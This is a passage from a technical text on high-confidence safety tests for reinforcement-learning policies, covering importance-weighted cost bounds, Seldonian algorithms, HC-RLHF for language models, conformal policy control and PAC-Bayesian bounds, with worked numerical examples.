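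They replace the limit with an estimate. For each logged episode, they multiply the exact per-step second moments in the situations that occurred, and they average the products over episodes. The estimate can be far too low, because actions with large ratios may lead to situations that are rare in the log. Suppose the behaviour policy takes one first action once in 100 episodes and the target policy takes it half the time. The policies differ at the second step only after that action, and the per-step second moment there is 25. The true $d_2$ is 625, but the estimate averages about 31.

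Metelli and colleagues also consider policies that are random only in their parameters, which are drawn at the start of each episode. The weight is then the ratio of two known parameter distributions. For normal distributions, a formula gives $d_2$ exactly, however long the episode. But a neural network may have thousands of parameters, and small changes to all of them can make $d_2$ enormous. For such networks, they replace $d_2/n$ with the reciprocal of the observed effective sample size, which they describe as approximate.

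That substitution brings back the original problem. In the rare-action log without any As, the average squared weight is 0.25, which is below the minimum possible $d_2$ of 1 and far below the actual value of 250. According to the 2025 paper, the squared weights have a heavier tail than the weights, so an estimate based on them cannot in general restore an exponential guarantee. When $d_2$ cannot be computed from the policies, a user who knows $W_{\max}$ can use it as an upper bound on $d_2$, and one who does not can use logarithmic smoothing or truncation.

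## Setting a safety threshold for one policy

Suppose the user chose one target policy without looking at the test data, for instance by training it on other episodes. The safety test computes the upper bound $U$ on the policy's expected cost and accepts the policy only if $U \le d$, where $d$ is the cost budget.

If the policy's true expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ is above $d$, the test can accept it only when $U \le d < J_C(\pi)$, which means the bound has failed. The bound fails with probability at most $\delta$, so the chance of accepting an unsafe policy is also at most $\delta$, whichever policy is tested.

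This does not mean that 95% of accepted policies are safe. Suppose a company tests 1,000 policies, each on its own data, and only 10 of them are safe. The test could accept about 50 of the 990 unsafe policies and at most 10 safe ones, so more than 80% of the accepted policies could be unsafe.

### The lowered budget

When the margin $m$ does not depend on the outcomes, the rule can be rearranged:

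$$\hat J_C + m \le d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \hat J_C \le d - m.$$

The user can therefore calculate the lowered budget, $d - m$, before seeing any costs. The margins of the t-test and the empirical Bernstein bound depend on the sample variance, so with those methods the user has to compute $U$ directly.

*Safety Game* (2025) limits the risk of a language model's answers to a budget $T$ by holding the estimated risk to a lower budget. Its risk measure is an average of differences between two estimated scores. If each score is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, each difference is wrong by at most $2\varepsilon$, so keeping the estimated average below $T - 2\varepsilon$ keeps the true average below $T$. If this error bound holds for all the scores at once with probability $1-\delta$, so does the guarantee. The weak point is $\varepsilon$, which the paper suggests estimating from repeated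 probing, paraphrased prompts or human judgments, because repeated probing cannot reveal an error that every probe shares.

The next table applies the fixed-weight Hoeffding margin to the running example, with $d = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The margin assumes independent episodes, costs between 0 and 1, and weights chosen without looking at the outcomes. It bounds the cost of the policy that produced the episodes, so it is suitable when the second clinic is considering the behaviour policy or when the user has already run a new policy in a trial.

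| Effective sample size | Margin | Highest estimated cost that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.027 | 0.223 |
| 200 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| 24 | 0.250 | 0.000 |
| 20 | 0.274 | −0.024 |

At an effective sample size of 20, the threshold is negative and no policy can pass, because a cost cannot be below zero. An estimate of exactly zero passes only if the margin is no larger than the budget, which requires

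$$n_{\text{eff}} \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2d^2} = \frac{2.996}{0.125} \approx 24.$$

The minimum grows quickly as the budget shrinks. It is about 600 for a budget of 0.05 and 15,000 for a budget of 0.01.

These minimums come from Hoeffding's bound, and other valid bounds can need less data. If the expected cost is above the budget $d$, each episode has a positive cost with probability above $d$, so the chance that $n$ episodes all have zero cost is below $(1-d)^n$. With equal weights, 11 zero-cost episodes are therefore enough to show at 95% confidence that a policy meets a budget of 0.25, and 299 are enough for a budget of 0.01.

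In practice the user also needs room for a policy that does some harm. By Hoeffding's inequality, the test accepts a policy with true cost $c$ at least 90% of the time if

$$n_{\text{eff}} \ge \frac{\big(\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)} + \sqrt{\ln 10}\big)^2}{2(d-c)^2}.$$

This comes to 235 for a true cost of 0.10 and about 2,110 for a true cost of 0.20.

### The price of importance weights

Now suppose that nobody has run the target policy, and that the 2,000 episodes come from a behaviour policy for which $d_2 = 10$. The population effective sample size is 200. The one-sided bound on the ordinary estimate has a margin of

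$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 10 \times 2.996}{2{,}000}} = 0.173,$$

which is twice the fixed-weight margin for the same effective sample size. The lowered budget falls from 0.163 to 0.077. A policy with an estimated cost of 0.12 would pass under the fixed-weight formula, which is not valid here, and fails under the valid one. Bringing the threshold back to 0.163 takes 8,000 episodes, and the minimum effective sample size rises from 24 to 96.

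Hoeffding's inequality applied to weight times outcome is even worse. The largest possible weight is at least $d_2$, so the margin is at least 0.27 and no policy could pass.

### Several costs and a return requirement

Berducci and Grosu give each safety requirement its own violation cost and its own budget. If later costs are discounted, each budget limits the probability of a violation only loosely. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 100 counts as 0.37 of an undiscounted one, so a budget of 0.10 would allow violations in 27% of episodes if they all occurred at that step.

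For bounds on $K$ costs and a return to hold together with probability $1-\delta$, the user can give each bound a failure probability of $\delta/(K+1)$. Suppose $\delta = 0.05$ and there are three harms, with budgets of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.02, and a minimum return. Each bound then has a failure probability of 0.0125, and with 2,000 equally weighted episodes the margin is 0.033. Subtracting the margin lowers the budgets to 0.217, 0.067 and −0.013, so no policy can pass the third test until the log contains about 5,500 episodes. Giving the third harm's bound a failure probability of 0.035 and the other three bounds 0.005 each reduces the requirement to about 4,200 episodes.

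If the policy must pass every test, a user who only wants to accept or reject it can use the full $\delta = 0.05$ for each bound instead of dividing it among them. A policy that exceeds one of its budgets can pass every test only if the bound on that cost fails, which has probability at most 0.05. The user needs to divide $\delta$ to rely on the values of all the bounds at once, or when one comparison requires two bounds to be correct.

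The return requirement is often such a comparison, since the natural minimum is the old policy's expected return, which the user can only estimate from a sample. Yeager and colleagues would switch policies only if the confidence interval for the new policy lies above the one for the current policy. This decision can be wrong if either bound fails, so each bound gets a failure probability of $\delta/2$. If 2,000 logged returns average 0.60, the upper bound on the old policy's return is 0.63, and the lower bound for the new policy must be at least 0.63.

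Bounding the difference in return directly avoids the second margin. Under the support condition, $(W_i - 1)R_i$ has expectation $J_R(\pi) - J_R(b)$, so one lower bound on this expectation, with the full $\delta$, is enough. The variance of $(W_i - 1)R_i$ is at most $d_2 - 1$, which is small when the policies are similar.

Even so, a policy exactly as good as the old one will hardly ever be shown to be better. A user who mainly wants to reduce harm may therefore set the floor slightly below the old return, say at 0.58 if the old return is known to be 0.60. The user must choose this allowance before seeing the new policy's results.

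### "No solution found" and the Seldonian framework

When a log is too small for any policy to pass, the test must be able to reject every policy. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) build this option into a general framework for machine learning, which they call Seldonian after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

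A conventional algorithm looks for the solution that scores best on some objective. In the Seldonian framework, the designer looks for an algorithm $a$ that does well on an objective $f$ and also satisfies

$$\Pr\big(g_i(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta_i \quad \text{for each constraint } i,$$

where $D$ is the data and $g_i$ is positive when the solution behaves unacceptably. For a cost budget, $g(\pi) = J_C(\pi) - d$. The probability concerns the algorithm because the policy it returns varies with the data, whereas each policy's true cost is fixed.

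In this framework, the user defines the harm and chooses $\delta_i$, and the designer ensures that the algorithm meets the constraint. The usual alternative is to subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, and the user must choose its size. A budget is easier to choose because it is in the same units as the harm, whereas the effect of a penalty depends on details of the problem that the user seldom knows.

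The formula limits the probability of violating each constraint separately, so with three constraints at $\delta_i = 0.05$, the framework alone allows at least one to be violated in up to 15% of cases. Thomas and colleagues also describe an algorithm that must keep the difference in average prediction error between two groups within $\pm\varepsilon$, and they test each side at $\delta/2$. This is safe but stricter than necessary, because the true difference cannot be both above $\varepsilon$ and below $-\varepsilon$.

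The guarantee is achievable only because the algorithm can return "no solution found". An algorithm has to satisfy the constraint without knowing the environment, and in some environments every new policy is harmful, so an algorithm that always had to return a new policy would violate the constraint there. As printed, the 2017 definition gives "no solution found" a positive $g$, which would count returning it as a violation. Chittepu and colleagues set this $g$ to zero, as the argument requires.

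The answer "no solution found" means only that the data did not show the policy to be safe. It is not evidence that the policy is unsafe. The user then keeps the existing policy, which works for insulin dosing, where the patient already has a treatment, but not where someone must choose a new policy or where the existing one is over budget. An algorithm that always gives this answer also satisfies every constraint, so the guarantee does not show that an algorithm is useful. A comparison of two Seldonian algorithms should therefore consider how often each returns a policy and how good that policy is.

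Thomas and colleagues tested the framework on simulated insulin dosing, with the constraint that low blood sugar not become more common than under the initial treatment. In 200 trials, a standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made it more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data. If the trials were independent, 200 without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. Because the constraint was relative to the initial treatment, a new treatment could satisfy it and still cause too much harm if the initial one already did.

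### A safety test for language models

Chittepu and colleagues applied the framework to language models in 2025. They started from Safe RLHF, a method for training on human preferences that keeps the model's average harm score below a limit $\tau$ but does not allow for sampling error in that average. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the model under a stricter limit. It then runs the t-test described earlier on held-out prompts and returns "no solution found" if the model fails.

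The test used no importance weights. Its proof requires the expected value of each harm score to equal the new model's expected cost, which is true only if the new model wrote the answers. The method must therefore have sampled fresh answers to the held-out prompts, although this isn't explicit in the paper. This is possible because a language model can answer thousands of prompts without anyone acting on the answers.

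The experiments used three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. To measure the failure rate, Chittepu and colleagues ran the method 30 times on the smallest, with $\tau = 0$, $\delta = 0.1$ and training sets of size 1,000, resampled from the same data. None of the returned models was unsafe. Thirty independent runs without an unsafe model would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, just below the permitted 10%, but resampled training sets are not fully independent. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment does not show whether the test would catch an unsafe model.

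In another experiment, LLaMA3.2-3B was trained at five limits, with only one run at each. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but not −9 or −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. As printed, the algorithm compares the upper bound with 0 instead of $\tau$, which would make the test too lenient at every limit except 0.

The stricter training did not make the models less helpful. On 100 new prompts, an AI judge rated HC-RLHF's version of LLaMA3.2-3B more helpful than Safe RLHF's 55 times and less helpful 30 times. It rated HC-RLHF's version more harmless 46 times and less harmless 29 times, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

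*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) applies a safety test to the return instead. Its method, POSTPI, guarantees a policy's performance with high confidence without direct knowledge of the true reward function.

### Guarantees on average and guarantees over many rounds

A safety test can only accept or reject the policy it receives. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, adjust the policy until it is safe enough. They assume a safe policy $b$ whose expected cost is already within a limit $\alpha$, and a more ambitious policy $\pi$. From these they construct a family of intermediate policies,

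$$\pi_\beta(a \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi(a \mid x),\; \beta\, b(a \mid x)\big).$$

A very small $\beta$ gives the safe policy, and a very large $\beta$ gives the ambitious policy. The method increases $\beta$ step by step. At each step it reweights the safe policy's data, adds one imaginary episode with the worst possible cost and the largest possible weight, and computes the self-normalised estimate. It uses the last $\beta$ before that estimate exceeds $\alpha$.

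The imaginary episode protects against actions missing from the log. In the rare-action example, a log of 1,000 decisions that never includes A has a total weight of 500.5 and an estimated cost of 0. Adding an imaginary A with a weight of 500 and a cost of 1 raises the estimate to 0.50, the true value. This protection depends on knowing the largest weight, which Prinster and colleagues estimate from samples in practice.

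The guarantee bounds the expected cost of the next episode, averaged over the logs that might have led to the choice of $\beta$. This average is at most $\alpha$ plus a term that grows with how much the choice of $\beta$ depends on any single episode. The theorem also requires exact weights, which take too much computation over many rounds, so the practical version approximates them.

A limit on the average cost across logs does not imply that a policy passes a safety test with the same limit, or the reverse. Suppose a procedure picks a policy with cost 0.15 from 90% of logs and one with cost 1 from the other 10%. Its average cost is 0.235, which meets a limit of 0.25, yet one log in ten leads to a policy that always causes harm. By Markov's inequality, a limit of $\alpha$ on the average keeps the chance of exceeding $d$ to at most $\alpha/d$. To match the running example's $d = 0.25$ and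 $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ would have to be 0.0125. A safety test with those settings allows an average cost of up to 0.29, since the accepted policy could have a cost of 0.25 for 95% of logs and 1 for the other 5%.

Conformal policy control can use part of a policy that a safety test would reject. Prinster and colleagues tried it on a synthetic version of protein design, in which a small language model proposes sequences, some of them infeasible. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals rose above 80%. With limits above 0.6, the method kept the share within the limit and found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. Limits this loose may suit an experiment where a failure only wastes an evaluation, but they are hardly suitable where a failure injures a patient.

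Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, again limit the failure probability, but in a setting where each new policy collects data for the next. They estimate the risk of every policy in a finite set, then estimate a margin $q$ such that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no policy's risk is underestimated by more than $q$. A policy is eligible if its estimated risk is at most $\alpha - q$, and if none is, the method uses a known safe policy. As before, the margin lowers the risk budget, but here it covers all the candidates at once, so the user can choose among the eligible policies after seeing the estimates.

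Guo and colleagues estimate $q$ with a form of bootstrap, so their guarantee holds only in the limit of a long history. It also applies to each round separately, so with $\delta = 0.1$ it allows an average of up to two unsafe rounds in twenty. In tests on breast cancer diagnosis, stock investment and a question-answering benchmark, the method had the lowest risk of those compared and kept violations within the permitted rate. In the diagnosis task, the limit on the rate of missed cancers was 0.04, with $\delta = 0.1$ and 500 runs.

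### The objection that strict bounds reject safe policies

A test can meet its guarantee about unsafe policies and still reject most of the safe ones. In their 2017 paper, Thomas and colleagues concede that bounds valid for every distribution tend to be overly conservative and may need an impractical amount of data. They therefore allow "quasi-Seldonian" algorithms, which use approximate methods such as the t-test or the bootstrap. They note that high-risk medical research routinely relies on such methods, and they ask designers to state the assumptions clearly.

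Suppose the user has run a policy for 200 episodes, each with a cost of 0 or 1, and the budget for the mean cost is 0.25. The table includes an exact binomial test, which calculates the probability of seeing as few harmful episodes as were observed, or fewer, if the true mean cost were 0.25.

| Test at $\delta = 0.05$ | Most harmful episodes accepted | Chance of accepting a true cost of 0.20 | Chance of accepting a true cost just above 0.25 |
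|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 32 | 9% | 0.15% |
| Exact binomial | 39 | 47% | 4.1% |
| t-test | 40 | 54% | 5.8% |

Hoeffding's test rejects a safe policy nine times out of ten, and it accepts unsafe policies far less often than the 5% the user allowed. The t-test slightly exceeds that 5%. The exact test stays within it and accepts the safe policy almost as often as the t-test, so the high rejection rate here comes from Hoeffding's loose bound rather than from requiring a strict guarantee. With importance weights, there is no equally simple exact test, and the t-test's error rate can be much higher.

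Guo and colleagues found a similar gap when they filtered claims in medical answers to limit the share of remaining claims that were false. A method based on concentration inequalities stayed within the limit but was much more conservative than their bootstrap method, which also met the required success rate over 1,000 random splits of the data.

The harm from a false rejection depends on the existing policy. If that policy causes harm in 30% of episodes and the new one in 10%, rejecting the new one leads to 20 avoidable harmful episodes per hundred. A very small $\delta$ is then less cautious than it seems, because it makes false rejections more likely. A very small $\delta$ makes sense when the existing policy is known to be acceptable and the new one could be much worse.

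### Expected cost and single episodes

A limit on expected cost constrains only the average, so a budget of 0.25 allows either a mild cost of 0.25 in every episode or a severe cost of 1 in one episode out of four. Even under a small budget, harm can become likely over a long period. If a policy causes severe low blood sugar on 1% of days, independently each day, a patient who follows it for a year has a 97% chance of at least one such day.

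The average is also over patients, so a policy that harms the same 5% of patients every day and never harms anyone else meets a budget of 0.05. Prinster and colleagues make the same point about their own guarantee, which is better suited to deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population than whether an action is safe for one person. Separate budgets for known groups help, but each group then needs enough data of its own.

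Negative costs allow another kind of offsetting. In Chittepu and colleagues' study, a very harmless answer has a large negative score, which can cancel a harmful answer's positive one. In the comparison with Safe RLHF, between 1% and 3% of HC-RLHF's answers were still harmful according to the cost model. A user who cares about the number of harmful answers should record a cost of 1 for each answer above the harm threshold and 0 for the rest. The budget then limits the proportion of harmful answers, though it doesn't identify which ones will be harmful.

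## Searching for a better policy without invalidating the safety test

A safety test's stated failure probability holds only if the user chose the policy without looking at the test data. Users usually want to search a large set of policies for one with a high return and an acceptable cost. If the search uses the same episodes as the test, it tends to pick a policy whose cost those episodes understate.

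### Overfitting to the weights

The importance-weighted estimate depends on the policy only through the weights of the logged episodes. A search can therefore raise the estimated return by making the episodes with the highest returns more probable, whether or not their actions caused those returns. Metelli and colleagues observe that, if the search has enough freedom in choosing the policy, the policy with the highest estimate puts as much probability as possible on the best outcome in the log.

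Suppose each episode has 20 decisions between two actions, and the behaviour policy picks each action with equal probability. The return is a random number between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the actions, so every policy has an expected return of 0.5. In a log of 2,000 episodes, the best return will be about 0.9995. A policy that repeats that episode's 20 actions gives it a weight of $2^{20}$, or about a million, and almost certainly gives every other episode a weight of zero. The self-normalised estimate of the policy's return is then 0.9995, and the ordinary estimate is 524.

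A search for a low cost can fail in the opposite way. The log contains at most 2,000 of the million possible action sequences. A policy that follows one of the missing sequences gives every logged episode a weight of zero, so its ordinary cost estimate is zero regardless of its true cost.

A policy can overfit the data even when its weights are small. Suppose 2,000 patients each receive one of two doses, chosen with equal probability, and 30% suffer harm whichever dose they get. A flexible policy could repeat the logged dose for the 1,400 patients who were unharmed and switch the dose for the 600 who were harmed. The weights are then 2 for the unharmed patients and 0 for the harmed ones, the observed effective sample size is 1,400, and the estimated cost is 0. Hoeffding's inequality with $W_{\max} = 2$ gives an upper bound of 0.055, but the true cost is still 0.30.

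The average weight here is 1.4, which is 18 standard errors above its expected value of 1, so checking it would expose the problem. But a search can also find a policy that passes this check. If the policy repeats the logged dose for only 1,000 of the unharmed patients and switches it for everyone else, the estimated cost is still 0 and the average weight is exactly 1.

### Testing many policies on the same data

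The same problem arises on a smaller scale when the user tests a short list of policies and keeps one that passes. In their paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues consider a search over two policies. Each test wrongly accepts an unsafe policy with probability up to $\delta$, so the chance that at least one does can be as high as $2\delta$.

If each unsafe policy independently has a 5% chance of passing its test ($\delta = 0.05$), the chance of accepting at least one is 9.75% for two policies, 64% for 20 and 99.4% for 100. Tests that use the same log are rarely independent. Tests of nearly identical policies tend to err together, which keeps the chance close to 5%, but when the policies act differently, their tests depend on different episodes and the chance can approach its upper limit of $k\delta$ for $k$ policies.

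### One candidate and one test on separate data

Thomas and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the log before the search begins. Their algorithm uses one fifth of the episodes to choose a single candidate and the other four fifths to test it once. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

The guarantee still holds because the test episodes did not influence the choice of candidate. Given the training episodes, the candidate is a fixed policy, so the single-policy bound applies to it with failure probability $\delta$, no matter how many policies the search considered or how badly it overfitted. But the test has 20% fewer episodes, which widens a margin proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ by 12%.

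A candidate that overfits will probably fail the test, so the algorithm tries to find one that will pass. For each policy $\pi$, it uses the training episodes to predict the lower bound $L(\pi)$ that the test would give, substituting the number of test episodes for the number of training episodes in the formula for the margin. With $\rho$ as the minimum acceptable return, it then maximises

$$f(\pi) = \begin{cases} \tilde J_R(\pi) & \text{if } L(\pi) \ge \rho, \\ L(\pi) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

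The search looks for the policy with the highest self-normalised estimate among those predicted to pass the safety test. If none is predicted to pass, it chooses the policy with the highest predicted bound.

With few training episodes, even this search finds candidates that look excellent and then fail. A second version therefore considers only mixtures of a new policy $\pi$ with the initial policy $\pi_0$:

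$$\mu_\alpha(a \mid s) = \alpha\,\pi(a \mid s) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_0(a \mid s).$$

If the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the mixture's probability must lie between 0.2 and 0.7. The algorithm chooses $\alpha$ by cross-validation, without using the test episodes. It splits the training episodes into as many as 20 parts, optimises on all but one, scores the result on the part left out, and repeats this for each part.

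Mixing also keeps the weights small. In the 20-decision example, a policy that always repeats one logged sequence has a weight of about a million on that sequence and an equally large second moment. A mixture with $\alpha = 0.1$ takes each action in the sequence with probability 0.55, so its largest weight is $1.1^{20}$, or about 6.7, and its second moment is 1.22.

Thomas and colleagues tried the algorithm on mountain car with $\delta = 0.05$, setting the minimum return to an estimate of the initial policy's return. With the strict truncation bound, the algorithm never changed the policy when given 50 episodes, and 900 were enough to improve it. Cross-validation reduced this to 400. The t-test needed fewer episodes than the truncation bound, and the bootstrap needed the fewest. With 5,000 episodes, all three methods reached an optimal policy.

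### Repeated rounds and the 2017 correction

Thomas and colleagues also run the algorithm repeatedly, in a procedure they call Daedalus. In each round it collects episodes with the best policy accepted so far, adds a fifth of them to the training set and the rest to the test set, and looks for a new candidate. When it accepts a policy, it empties the test set, because the old test results have affected which policy collects the next training data.

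Each round has a failure probability of at most $\delta$. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of accepting at least one unsafe policy over $k$ rounds was at most $2\delta$. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects this limit to $\min(1, k\delta)$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the limit after ten rounds is therefore 50% instead of 10%, and it reaches 100% after 20 rounds. If the rounds were independent, the limit after ten rounds would be $1-(1-\delta)^{10}$, or about 40%. Thomas leaves open whether this smaller limit holds, because all the rounds share training data.

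A user who wants a total failure probability of 0.05 can allow round $k$ a failure probability of $0.05/(k(k+1))$. This works for any number of rounds, since these shares add up to at most 0.05. In the tenth round, a Hoeffding margin would then be 60% wider than at $\delta = 0.05$.

The published error rates come from a variant, Daedalus2, which keeps the old test episodes after accepting a policy. Its test set grows each round, but the old test episodes can influence the candidates they later help to test. Thomas and colleagues recommend this variant anyway, because they expect the caution of the strict bound to outweigh the small bias. The error rate on mountain car was below 0.6% for every bound, and there were no errors on a gridworld or an advertising task. These results suggest that reusing the data did little damage on these tasks, though the advertising results average just ten trials.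 The safety guarantee still covers Daedalus2 only until its first change of policy.

### Bounds for every policy in a class

Another solution is to prove a bound that holds for every policy in a class at once. The user can then search with the whole log and choose any policy whose upper bound on cost is within the budget. Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024), in *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning*, distinguish these bounds from bounds for a single policy, which they call evaluation bounds. The 5% of logs on which an evaluation bound fails can differ between policies, so in a large class, the bound may well fail for some policy on any given log.

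A union bound keeps the safety test valid for $K$ policies listed before anyone looks at the data. Giving each policy a failure probability of $\delta/K$ replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the margin with $\ln(K/\delta)$. The table applies this to the one-sided bound on cost, with 2,000 episodes, $\delta = 0.05$ and a second moment $d_2$ of 10 for every policy.

| Procedure | Margin |
|---|---|
| One policy fixed in advance, all 2,000 episodes | 0.173 |
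| Any search on 400 episodes, one test on 1,600 | 0.194 |
| Union bound over 2 policies | 0.192 |
| Union bound over 100 policies | 0.276 |
| Union bound over 1,000,000 policies | 0.410 |

The union bound's margin grows slowly with the number of policies, but testing on separate data gives a narrower margin when there are three or more. With 100 policies and a budget of 0.25, no policy can pass the test under the union bound. However, the union bound lets the user choose among the policies using all 2,000 episodes instead of 400.

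The union bound fails for a neural network, because its parameters can take infinitely many values. PAC-Bayesian bounds handle this case by treating the result of the search as a probability distribution over policies. The user fixes a prior distribution $P$ before seeing the data and may then choose any distribution $Q$ afterwards. Aouali and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bound that David McAllester introduced in 1998, for losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $Q$ simultaneously,

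$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{true loss}] \le \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{average loss in the data}] + \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how far the search has moved from the prior. If the prior is uniform over $K$ policies and $Q$ picks just one, the divergence is $\ln K$, much as in the union bound. If $Q$ is spread evenly over a tenth of the policies, the divergence is only $\ln 10$, whatever the value of $K$. The penalty for searching is therefore smaller when the search finds a broad region of good policies than when it picks a single one.

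McAllester's bound does not cover importance-weighted outcomes, which can be far above 1. Aouali and colleagues prove a version for single decisions that does, and that also allows modified weights, such as capped ones. The error in either direction is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{KL} + \ln(4\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}} + \frac{\text{KL} + \ln(4/\delta)}{\lambda n} + B + \frac{\lambda}{2}V,$$

where KL is the same divergence and $\lambda$ is a positive number fixed in advance. The first term covers chance variation in the contexts. $B$ bounds the bias from modifying the weights and is zero for ordinary weights. $V$ adds the second moment of the weights, computed over all actions in the logged contexts, to the average squared product of weight and outcome in the log.

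In the earlier two-action example, $d_2$ is 1.56. Suppose the policies in $Q$ have that second moment on average and harm occurs in 10% of 2,000 decisions. With the best $\lambda$ for each case, the margin is 0.13 when $Q$ equals the prior, 0.18 when the divergence is 5, and 0.29 when it is 20. The last margin alone exceeds a budget of 0.25. A search must therefore stay close to a prior that was good to begin with, and the behaviour policy is a natural centre for that prior.

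These bounds also show why a search for a low cost should add a margin to each estimate and compare the resulting upper bounds, a principle called pessimism. Let $m(\pi)$ bound the error for every policy at once. If $\hat\pi$ has the lowest upper bound on cost and $\pi^*$ has the lowest true cost, then

$$J_C(\hat\pi) \le \hat J_C(\hat\pi) + m(\hat\pi) \le \hat J_C(\pi^*) + m(\pi^*) \le J_C(\pi^*) + 2m(\pi^*).$$

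The log only has to be informative about the best policy. A bad policy with a misleadingly low estimate has a large margin, so the search is unlikely to choose it. The user needs only the first inequality to show that $\hat\pi$ meets a budget. The remaining inequalities show that $\hat\pi$ was a good choice.

*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, from May 2026, extends this approach from the average outcome to its whole distribution. It considers single decisions with known behaviour probabilities and policies that always take the same action in a given context. For every policy in the class at once, the estimated probability that the outcome is below any given level is wrong by at most

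$$(\sigma_\pi + 2)\sqrt{\frac{8}{n}\left(\ln\frac{20}{\delta} + D\ln(nK^2)\right)} + r_\pi.$$

Here $K$ is the number of actions, and $\sigma_\pi$ is the root-mean-square weight that the actions chosen by $\pi$ would have in the logged contexts. The term $r_\pi$ is the share of contexts in which the behaviour policy never takes the action that $\pi$ chooses, so these contexts widen the bound without making it infinite. $D$, the Natarajan dimension, measures how flexible the policy class is. It is the largest number of contexts for which we can pick two different actions per context and find policies in the class that produce every combination of those picks. The policy that switched doses for the harmed patients came from a class of unlimited dimension, for which the bound is infinite.

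A bound on the whole distribution also bounds measures of severe harm, such as the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes. The error in that average can be 20 times the error in the distribution, whereas the factor is 1 for the mean of an outcome between 0 and 1.

The bound is informative only with very large logs. With two equally likely actions, 2,000 decisions, $\delta = 0.05$ and a dimension of 5, it is 1.8, although no probability can be wrong by more than 1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about a million decisions. The paper proves that the rate at which the chosen policy approaches the best one cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors, but the constants are still large.

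### Penalising uneven weights during training

A third approach discourages the search from making the weights uneven in the first place. In 2018, Metelli and colleagues built a training algorithm, POIS, on their Cantelli bound. It collects $N$ episodes with the current policy and then searches for parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i W_i R_i - \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\hat d_2}{N}}, \qquad \lambda = \sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}},$$

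for returns between 0 and 1, where $\hat d_2$ is the estimated second moment of the weights. Each step of the search is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha_k\, G(\theta_k)^{-1}\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_k).$$

A line search sets the step size $\alpha_k$. The matrix $G$ can be the Fisher information, which measures how much a change in the parameters changes the policy's behaviour. When the steps stop helping, the algorithm collects new episodes with the new policy and starts again.

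In the Cartpole task, where the policy must balance a pole on a moving cart, $\delta = 0.2$ kept the effective sample size large but stopped the policy from reaching the optimum. The best value was 0.4. As $\delta$ approached 1, the effective sample size fell and performance got worse. With linear policies, POIS clearly outperformed two standard algorithms, TRPO and PPO, on Cartpole but did worse than both on the inverted pendulum. Metelli and colleagues attribute the worse result to whole-episode weights, which give no credit to good actions in a bad episode. With neural networks, the main version of POIS came close to TRPO on four tasks, scoring 4,843 against 4,870 on Cartpole.

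POIS does not certify that a policy is safe. A $\delta$ of 0.4 would allow the bound to fail 40% of the time even for a policy fixed in advance, and the search chooses the policy after seeing the episodes. The objective also covers only return, and the algorithm runs each new policy without testing it first.

In the 20-decision example, the penalty can fail for policies that repeat each action of the luckiest episode with probability $p$. With $\delta = 0.05$, $\lambda$ is 4.36, and the objective is about 0.40 at $p = 0.5$ (the behaviour policy), 0.38 at $p = 0.6$, 0.49 at $p = 0.7$ and 424 at $p = 1$, although every one of these policies has a true return of 0.5. The penalty is proportional to the square root of $d_2$, but the lucky episode's weight grows faster, so its contribution eventually exceeds the penalty. A local search that takes small steps from $p = 0.5$ may never get past the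 dip and so may avoid the false maximum at $p = 1$, but the objective itself does not rule it out. Using the self-normalised estimate, which cannot exceed 1, would also remove this maximum.

### Effective sample size as a brake on language-model training

Language-model training can use the observed effective sample size for a similar purpose. Long answers take time to generate, so many systems keep updating the model while an older version is still generating them, and the updates must then reweight those answers. *Stable Asynchrony* (February 2026) reports on Qwen2.5-7B as it trains on mathematics problems, using answers from versions up to ten updates old. The effective sample size collapsed first. The model then moved sharply away from the version that generated the answers, and its accuracy fell.

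The paper's method, VCPO, multiplies the usual learning rate $\eta$ by a factor that depends on the batch:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\rho_{\text{off}}}{\rho_{\text{on}}}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{effective sample size}}{\text{batch size}}.$$

The reference value $\rho_{\text{on}}$ comes from training on fresh answers. If it is 0.9 and the ratio in the current batch is 0.1, the learning rate falls to $\sqrt{0.1/0.9} = 1/3$ of its original value. The square root comes from a rule of thumb for Adam-family optimisers, under which the learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size.

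For a batch of $B$ answers, the update direction is

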